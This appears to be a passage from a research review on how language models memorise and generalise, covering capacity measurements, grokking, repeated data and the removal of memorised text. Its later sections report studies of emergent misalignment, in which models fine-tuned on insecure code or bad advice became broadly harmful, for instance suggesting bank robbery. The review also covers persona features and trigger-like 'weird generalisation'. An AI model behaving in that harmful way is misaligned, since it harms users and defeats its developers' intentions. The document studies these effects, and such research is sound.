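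The sequence of memorising, waiting and generalising therefore can't describe a whole pretraining run. But researchers can still test predictions drawn from the toy models. A model should memorise its data if they fit within its capacity and rely on general patterns if they don't. It should memorise passages that occur many times and lose some of its general abilities as a result, as Jermyn's networks did when he repeated examples. And if memorised passages have their own representations, researchers should be able to remove those passages without much damage to the rest of the model.

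### How much a model can store

To measure what a model has memorised, we need a definition that excludes what it could work out. A model that gives the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it. Reciting a passage doesn't prove that a model memorised it either, because the right prompt can make a model output almost any text.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues solve this by comparing the model with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the kind of text in question. They define the unintended memorisation of a text *x* as

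*H*(*x* | reference) − *H*(*x* | reference and model),

where *H* is the length in bits of the shortest description of *x* that someone could write with the help of the models named after the bar. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so they estimate it from probabilities. A model that gives a text the probability *p* makes it possible to encode that text in −log₂ *p* bits.

Suppose the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻¹⁰. The sentence takes 40 bits to encode with the reference alone and 10 bits with the better of the two models, so the trained model has memorised 30 bits. If the trained model had given the sentence a probability of 2⁻⁴⁵, it would have memorised nothing. The result depends on the reference, because any general pattern the reference missed also counts as memorised. Morris and colleagues reduced this problem by training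 the reference on much more text.

"How much do language models memorize?" measured capacity by training transformers on random tokens, where there is nothing to generalise. Each token was chosen from 2,048 possibilities and so contained 11 bits, which makes 704 bits for a sequence of 64 tokens. As the number of sequences grew, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most compact way to store the data.

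Song and Ye used the same approach for their tiny transformers and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. Much of the gap probably comes from what they counted. In their division task, only the answer to each question counts, although the network also uses parameters to tell thousands of questions apart. In a random sequence, every token counts, so a model that recognises a sequence from its first few tokens can gain bits on all the others. The networks also differed in design and training. Song and Ye present their figure as the storage their networks achieved, not as an upper limit. Other researchers counted facts and found about 2 bits per parameter, so capacity seems to vary with the kind of data.

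Morris and colleagues then trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. Unintended memorisation rose with the size of the training set until the models reached capacity, then fell as they relied more on general patterns. Test loss showed double descent, peaking when the amount of information in the data was close to the model's capacity. The researchers suggest that once a model can no longer store examples separately, it has to share information between them, which makes it generalise.

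Their abstract calls this change grokking, but the change appears in a comparison of separate models trained on different amounts of text. The comparison shows that models with too much data to memorise generalise better, not that any one model memorised first and generalised later.

An ordinary pretraining run is far beyond this point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text takes up about 7 terabytes, almost 2,000 times as much. Text can be compressed, but not nearly enough to fit in the model.

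If models can't store most of their training text, it should be hard to tell whether they trained on a given passage. Morris and colleagues tested this with membership inference, which in its simplest form guesses that a passage was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. They fitted a formula to results from small models and used it to predict how well the method would work on models with 1.5 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they predicted a score of 0.95 for a model trained on about 19 million examples and 0.55 for one trained on 171 million. The actual scores were 0.96 and 0.55. For models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, which they say includes all contemporary language models, the formula predicts that the method will do no better than chance.

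They also prompted models with the beginnings of passages. With large training sets, the models completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so generalisation could explain the successes. These results describe average passages that occur once in the training data, and do not show what happens to text that occurs many times.

### Signs of delay in a large model

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) nevertheless report grokking in a model that saw its data about once. They studied OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using ten versions saved at equal intervals during pretraining. They took 10,000 training samples and 10,000 test samples from each of four areas: maths, code, common sense and organic chemistry.

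The researchers counted a training sample as memorised once its loss was below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each version of the model to follow instructions and tested it on benchmark questions, after removing the 10% that the model was most likely to have seen in training.

The training samples reached the threshold at different times, and benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after many samples had done so. More samples had to reach it before scores rose in maths and code than in the other two areas. Li and colleagues then grouped the training samples by when their loss settled, grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them reliably, and paired the groups with the most similar text. In the four maths pairs they show, accuracy rose after training loss settled, and the delay was longer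 for samples whose loss settled later. They call this local grokking because there is no single moment when the whole model starts to generalise.

Part of this pattern comes from how the questions were grouped. If researchers select questions because the model began to answer them reliably at a certain step, accuracy on those questions will jump at that step. The evidence for grokking is therefore that the jump comes after the loss on matching training samples has settled. Li and colleagues also focused on training samples whose loss settled early, which leaves more time for a jump to follow.

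The main objection is that a low loss on text seen about once may already reflect generalisation. Li and colleagues set a separate loss threshold for each area so that 20–25% of the samples would count as memorised before the end of training. To test whether the exact value mattered, they tried thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, and at 1.5 about 22%. If it could recite the passage, its loss would be close to zero. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* puts the typical loss of a much smaller model, with 800 million parameters, at roughly 2.0. The comparison is rough, because the text and the way it was split into tokens were different, but it suggests that many of the "memorised" samples were just fairly easy to predict.

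Li and colleagues partly accept this. They note that the loss on some text may settle before the model has trained on it, and that earlier studies might have called this generalisation. It is not memorising in the sense that applies to small networks. Their results are better described as a delay between two kinds of generalisation, predicting text on a subject and answering questions about it. That delay need not involve a change of mechanism. A maths answer is usually wrong if any step is wrong, so accuracy can stay low for a long time while the model gets better at the individual steps.

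Comparing OLMoE's loss on its training samples with its loss on similar text it never saw would help settle this. If the loss falls equally on both, the model has learned general patterns. If it falls further on the training samples, the difference measures how much the model has memorised.

Li and colleagues also looked for changes inside the model. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For each sample, they listed the most heavily used experts in every layer. They then counted the edits needed to turn one sample's list into another's.

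After the training loss had settled, the lists of experts used for samples from the same area became more alike. This change was largest in the early layers, while in the last layer the lists became less alike. The similarity between the lists for maths and code samples showed no steady trend, so the model wasn't just using the same experts for everything. This is reasonable evidence that the model keeps learning to share computation between related texts after its loss on them has stopped falling.

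The similarity of the lists also followed benchmark accuracy closely, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.98 in absolute value. Li and colleagues propose using such measures to monitor generalisation without running benchmarks. However, each correlation uses at most ten versions of the model, and they excluded versions from before accuracy began its steady rise. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated over so few points. Li and colleagues saw the same changes in a 55-million-parameter model they trained themselves. This supports the finding about experts, but they again defined memorising by low, stable loss, so the main objection still applies.

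### The plateau before facts are learned

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues found a clearer delay. They trained a transformer with 44 million parameters (not counting its embeddings) on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. The same person appeared in many differently worded biographies. They tested the model on sentences about these people, using wording it had not seen for the person in question, so memorising whole sentences would not have been enough.

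The model first learned how common each answer was overall, for example which universities appear most often. Its performance then plateaued at exactly the best level possible using these frequencies alone, without any information about individuals. It began to learn which facts belonged to which person only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

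During the plateau, the model was building the attention circuit it needed to recall facts. To show this, Zucchet and colleagues trained new models from scratch but replaced each one's attention patterns with those from a saved version of the first model. The new models learned faster when the saved version came from later in the plateau, and those given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau of their own.

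They think learning is slow without this circuit because the model can't connect a wrong answer to the person's name. If the model predicts the wrong birthplace while attending mostly to words such as "native of", training adjusts how it handles those words instead of correcting what it stores about that person. Attention to the names increased throughout the plateau, which supports this explanation.

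The model learns general statistics first, then a general method for looking up facts, and only then large numbers of individual facts, which is almost the reverse of memorising first and generalising later. Learning a birthplace is hard to classify as either memorising or generalising. The model has to store it because it can't work it out from other examples, but the stored fact helps with sentences the model has never seen.

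The length of the plateau depends on the data. When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model then learned the rare people more slowly. Changing the frequencies during training worked better than keeping them fixed. Real text is also very uneven, so language models may form such circuits early, using well-known people and places, and then apply them to obscure ones. The experiments don't test this directly. They do show that learning facts about individuals also made the model overconfident in its predictions about people it had never encountered.

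### What happens when text is repeated

Pretraining most resembles the toy experiments when the same text occurs many times. In 2022, Danny Hernandez and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained models on 100 billion tokens each. Usually, 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a small set of repeated text.

Repetition did the most harm at an intermediate number of repeats. A few repeats did little harm, as did a very large number of repeats of a tiny set. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model did about as well on new text as one half its size. In extreme cases, when 90% of the text was repeated, test loss showed double descent during training.

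Hernandez and colleagues explain why training would accept such a bad exchange. The larger model has a loss of about 2.0 and the model half its size about 2.2, while perfectly memorised text has a loss of zero. If memorising the repeated 10% makes the model as bad as the smaller one on everything else, the average loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is still slightly below 2.0. The exchange only arises if the repeated text is small enough to memorise but large enough to use a lot of capacity. This would explain why the damage is greatest at a middling number of repeats.

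Repeated data harmed the models' ability to copy text from the prompt much more than their general performance. When repeated data made up 3% of the training data, the worst number of repeats made models copy only as well as models a third of their size, while their overall loss matched that of models about 13% smaller. Their induction heads were also weaker. This is good evidence that memorising can damage a general circuit in a language model, as it can in toy models. The researchers did not show that the memorised text had taken over the circuit's parameters.

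Later work found that repeating a whole dataset can be much less harmful. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compare each repeated run with runs on entirely new text. If a model trains on *D* tokens in total, of which *U* are different, they define the value of a repeated token as

*η* = (*U*ₑ − *U*) / (*D* − *U*),

where *U*ₑ is the amount of new text that would give the same loss in one pass. For example, suppose a model goes over 1 billion tokens four times and ends with the loss it would have reached on 3.4 billion new tokens. The 3 billion repeated tokens were then worth 2.4 billion new ones, so *η* is 0.8.

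In their main experiments, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens dropped to half after about four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The extra loss, compared with training on the same number of new tokens, was approximately

0.02 × (extra passes × parameters / different tokens)^1.07

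bits per byte of text. With five passes over 1 billion tokens, this is about 0.01 for a model with 125 million parameters and 0.02 for one with 250 million.

The formula helps explain why earlier studies seemed to disagree about model size. If the amount of text is fixed, a larger model has less text per parameter and benefits from fewer passes over it. In separate runs on a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. If the text grows with the model, the best number hardly changes. Chai and Xiong also found that concentrating the same number of repeated tokens on fewer passages increases the loss. This is consistent with the severe damage reported in 2022, when a very small part of the data was repeated very often.

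Repeating text can also make a model worse. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a suitable comparison ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that too many passes over 200 million tokens raised the loss of 300-million-parameter models. Weight decay helps, as it does in small networks. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), strong weight decay reduced overfitting on repeated data by about 70%.

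These findings are becoming more relevant. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) argues that computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, so developers will have to train on the same text many times. This would bring pretraining closer to the toy experiments, but Chai and Xiong tested only up to 16 passes in their main experiments, while Nanda and colleagues' addition network needed about 10,000.

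### How models hold memorised text

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the weights a model uses to recite text from those it uses for everything else. The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move slightly in a particular direction.

For a single memorised passage, some directions have high curvature, because a small change along them makes the model lose the exact wording. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every passage. Averaged over all the passages, the first has a curvature of 0.01 and the second has 1. Weights that the model uses only for reciting should therefore have low average curvature.

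Merullo and colleagues estimated average curvature in OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix they studied, they measured how strongly each input direction was active and how strongly each output direction affected the loss. The product of these two measurements estimates the curvature of the component that connects the two directions. They then removed the components with the lowest curvature from three late layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature in the matrices they edited.

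Before the edit, the model could reproduce almost all of a set of passages from its training data. Afterwards it reproduced 3.4% of them exactly. It also reproduced 16% of a separate set of famous quotations, compared with 60% after an existing method that requires training on examples of the text to be removed. The edit did some general damage, raising the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 19.0 to 22.8.

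Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| **Logical reasoning** | 95–106% |
| **Answering questions from a text in the prompt** | 93–99% |
| **Answering factual questions from memory** | 74–86% |
| **Arithmetic** | 66–74% |
| **Reciting memorised text** | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit barely affected common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on company chief executives dropped by 78%. This pattern makes sense if the model uses the same weights for many common facts but more specialised ones for rare facts.

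Merullo and colleagues don't conclude that the model memorises its arithmetic, because a precise algorithm that the model seldom needs would also have low average curvature. The result is therefore compatible with both Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix and Nikankin and colleagues' narrow rules. Arithmetic may also just be easier to damage, since a small error in the activations can change a digit but may not affect a general argument.

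How much curvature itself matters is also uncertain. A simpler edit, which removed the weakest components of the weight matrices without measuring curvature, worked about as well on the 7-billion-parameter model. It left 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the curvature method was clearly better on the quotations.

The researchers also tested an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images, so they knew exactly what it had memorised. Before the edit, the model gave the random label for 82% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%. The model had evidently already learned the general solution, which the memorised labels had been overriding, as in Nanda and colleagues' addition network before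 its test accuracy jumped.

These findings partly agree with the idea that a network stores each memorised example as a feature in superposition. In both accounts, memorised examples depend on directions that few other examples use. But Merullo and colleagues removed many directions at once and did not look for a direction specific to a single passage. The directions they studied also fell far short of separating memorised passages from other text. In one late layer, the half with the lowest curvature responded only about 23% more strongly to memorised passages. The researchers think memorised text is probably spread over many weights.

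Researchers could test the idea more directly by removing only the directions that matter most to one memorised passage. If that passage has its own neurons, the model should still recite the other passages perfectly. If the passages are in superposition, the model should also get slightly worse at reciting other passages whose directions overlap with the removed ones.

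## Does the efficiency argument predict how fine-tuned language models generalise?

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model, which means they train it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it answers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also greatly change a model's answers to requests unlike those examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment ("misaligned" means that a model behaves harmfully or against its developers' intentions).

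Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and got the same effect from bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Good advice on these subjects had no such effect. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. How often models give such answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

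A model can fit the insecure code by learning to write insecure code and otherwise staying the same, or by becoming harmful in general. Varma and colleagues explained a similar choice in modular addition by efficiency, since weight decay favours the solution with the smaller parameter norm. If this also holds for fine-tuning, becoming harmful in general should take a smaller change to the model than becoming harmful in one subject only.

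### Training a model to be harmful only in medicine

Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They fine-tuned a 48-layer model on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

The narrow solution, in which the model gives bad advice only about medicine, was hard to get. When good advice on other subjects was mixed into the training data, the model still became generally misaligned even with bad medical advice making up only a sixth of the data. Reducing that share further removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

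They therefore penalised changes in behaviour outside medicine, using the loss

cross-entropy on bad medical advice + *β* × KL.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the original and fine-tuned models on other subjects. It is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. With a large enough *β*, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller *β*, some models learned the general solution too weakly for it to show. They seemed to give bad advice only about medicine, but became misaligned in general when the researchers scaled up the change made by fine-tuning.

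Soligo and colleagues made this comparison for three kinds of change to layer 24. One was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations. The other two were a small and a larger LoRA adapter, which add extra matrices and train them while the original weights stay fixed.

To measure efficiency, they scaled each trained change up and down and recorded the training loss at each norm. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller norm. To measure stability, they replaced the change *x* with

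√(1 − *ε*²) *x* + *ε* *y*,

where *y* is random noise at right angles to *x*. As *ε* grew, the training loss of the narrow solution rose faster. Finally, they removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution. The model became misaligned in general, so the general solution does not win only because training happens to find it first.

Oddly, a generally harmful model fits *medical* examples better than the narrow model does. This may be because the narrow model has to decide whether a question is medical, and rare mistakes can greatly increase cross-entropy loss. Suppose the general model gives every training answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. The narrow model gives 95% of the answers a probability of 0.9 but fails to recognise the other 5% as medical and gives them 0.01. Its average probability is higher, at 0.86, but so is its loss, at 0.33. However, language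 models should rarely fail to recognise a medical question, which weakens this explanation.

### How close is the parallel with modular addition?

The two cases match on several points, although neither team tested the other's case, so the parallel is an analogy.

| | Modular addition | Bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Solutions** | Memorised sums, or an addition circuit | Harmful in medicine only, or in general |
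| **What the norm measures** | All the network's parameters | The change made by fine-tuning |
| **More efficient solution** | Addition, given enough data | Harmful in general |
| **Test of the preference** | With most of the data removed, a network that can add goes back to memorising | With the penalty removed, a narrow model becomes harmful in general |
| **Solution that people want** | The general one | The narrow one, or neither |

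In Soligo and colleagues' experiment, the general solution also had the lower training loss, even when each solution had its best norm. This better fit could bias training towards the general solution without weight decay. The general solution lacks this advantage in modular addition, where both solutions can fit the training data perfectly.

Fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained model, whereas the addition network builds its circuits from random weights. A narrow solution uses the model's pretrained concept of medicine, and a general one uses its concept of harmfulness. Each solution's efficiency depends on how the model already represents the concept it uses, so we cannot predict it by counting training examples.

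Nobody has shown that fine-tuning has an equivalent of the critical dataset size, although there are hints of one. When Soligo and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on very few examples, it stayed narrow, up to a limit of about four examples with a small adapter and between 15 and 25 with a larger one. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects increased general misalignment by more than the variety of the data or the merging of separately trained changes could explain. The efficiency argument would predict both results, because a narrow solution has to cover more cases as the data become more varied. However, neither experiment found a dataset size at which the narrow and general solutions are equally efficient.

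The theory also implies that the strength of weight decay should not affect which solution training prefers. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide a partial test. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one subject and measured the rate of unsafe answers there, *p*, and in another subject, *q*. Across models and training settings, the rates approximately followed

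Φ⁻¹(*q*) = *a* + *b* Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope *b* measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, changing the weight decay altered the slope by at most 0.13. This agrees with the efficiency argument, but also with any account in which norm plays no part.

Restricting training to the last three layers had a larger effect. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on medical advice and tested them on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 if they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. Suppose *p* rises from 50% to 84% and *q* starts at 10%. Then *q* rises to about 26% with the steeper slope and 18% with the shallower one. The choice of layers therefore affects how far unsafe behaviour spreads. Excessive flattery, however,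 spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

### Does misalignment appear late?

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) say that the original study of emergent misalignment drew an analogy with grokking. They looked for a similar delay by fine-tuning 12 open models on insecure code and comparing them with models trained on secure code.

In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill by step 8 of 40, with no significant loss of alignment. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply. In the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the skill at the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. Stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the skill in five of those runs.

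The evidence for a switch between solutions is weak, although the order of events resembles grokking. The models went through their data only once, whereas a network that groks fits a fixed training set and then keeps training on it. The researchers also dated the onset by statistical significance, so they would have detected a gradual change only once it was large enough.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more continuous relationship, in which models with lower loss on the narrow training data were in most cases more misaligned in general. The researchers also varied the learning schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, looking for a solution that fitted the data equally well with clearly less misalignment, but found none. We would expect this if the general solution is easier to reach, but changing the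 schedule is a weak way to search for alternatives. Soligo and colleagues had to penalise changes in behaviour outside medicine to get a model that often gave bad medical advice without being misaligned in general.

Only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models developed emergent misalignment with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Perhaps the general solution is more efficient only in some models, or 40 training steps were too few for the others to reach it. Insecure code also seems to cause emergent misalignment less readily than bad advice does, so the result may not hold for models fine-tuned on other subjects.

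### Old bird names and a nineteenth-century model

Harmless training data can have broad effects. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported what they called weird generalisation. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the Betley team's experiments, in which GPT-4.1 learned to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century, even when the subject wasn't birds. The effect was much weaker in open models.

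In another case, a model learned only to match numbers with cities, for example 91 with "Danzig", the German name of Gdańsk. It then brought up German nationalism and Nazi-era history unprompted. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) replicated this on Qwen3-14B.

Fine-tuning can also lead to either a narrow solution or a general one. For example, a model trained to give old bird names may use old names only for birds, or it may answer other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century too. Clarke and colleagues found a way to strengthen the general effect in open models. They put the name Michael before each request that had an old bird name as its answer. After training on 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it gave nineteenth-century answers to at most 10% of general questions that mentioned Michael. When they added 20,000 examples with other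 people's names and modern bird names, the figure rose to 72% for Qwen and 77% for Gemma.

The proposed explanation uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights. In the original examples, the bird task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the old-fashioned style. If the model represents the task three times as strongly as the name, the penalty makes the task account for nine tenths of the effect, because each share is proportional to the square of the signal's strength. The style then hardly appears when the question isn't about birds. The modern examples contain the task without the style, so the model has to attribute the style to the name, and the style carries over to any question that mentions Michael.

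This resembles the efficiency argument, since a penalty on weight size favours some solutions over others that also fit the data. But here the penalty initially favours the solution tied to birds, so efficiency does not always favour the broader solution. Adding data can also change which solution fits.

Some weird generalisation happens without fine-tuning. The post *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that examples in the prompt can make several models adopt a persona, such as a US president. The models' weights don't change, so the size of a weight change can't explain the result. But the method failed with the bird names and the German cities, so those cases may depend more on fine-tuning.

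### Personas from pretraining

The efficiency argument doesn't explain why such a small change is enough to make a model generally harmful. A popular explanation is that the model already represents harmful characters, or personas, and fine-tuning only has to strengthen them.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations suppressed the misalignment. They also trained models by reinforcement learning, which scores each answer instead of giving the model an example to imitate. These models still became misaligned, which suggests that general harmfulness is "easy to specify" because the model already has a representation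 of it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This makes pretraining text a plausible source of the personas, although finding matching text doesn't prove that it created them.

Nadaf tested whether a persona representation exists before fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers after describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, and used the differences in activations to find a small set of persona directions. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced general misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

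This is strong causal evidence for that model, but blocking the directions also removed the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show why the model learned the general solution rather than the narrow one. Nadaf also found that the loss was about seven times as sharply curved along the persona directions as along random ones, whereas a simple bias towards roomier solutions might lead us to expect it to be flat there.

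*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that fine-tuning switches on a single evil persona. In 12 combinations of models and datasets, a fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to prompts that the original model had represented as similar to the training data. The average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answers was −0.73, but the researchers had averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation. Models told to act as an evil persona did not show this pattern.

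The format of the data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, general misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.04. The "general" solution may therefore be several solutions, each covering prompts that resemble its training data. If so, we can infer little about insecure code from the efficiency measurements for medical advice.

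They may not apply to every method of fine-tuning either. Soligo and colleagues measured efficiency only for steering vectors and LoRA adapters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that LoRA moves Qwen2.5 models towards a misaligned persona, while training all the weights moves them away from it. However, Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe advice spread to other subjects about as strongly with LoRA as with training all the weights.

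Surface features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says researchers disagree about why models generalise so broadly, partly because differences between experiments make the explanations hard to compare.

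The model's stage of pretraining also matters. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning different pretraining checkpoints on the same insecure code made some more misaligned and others slightly safer. The direction of the effect changed repeatedly during pretraining. If efficiency determines the outcome, which solution is more efficient must also change repeatedly as the model's representations develop.
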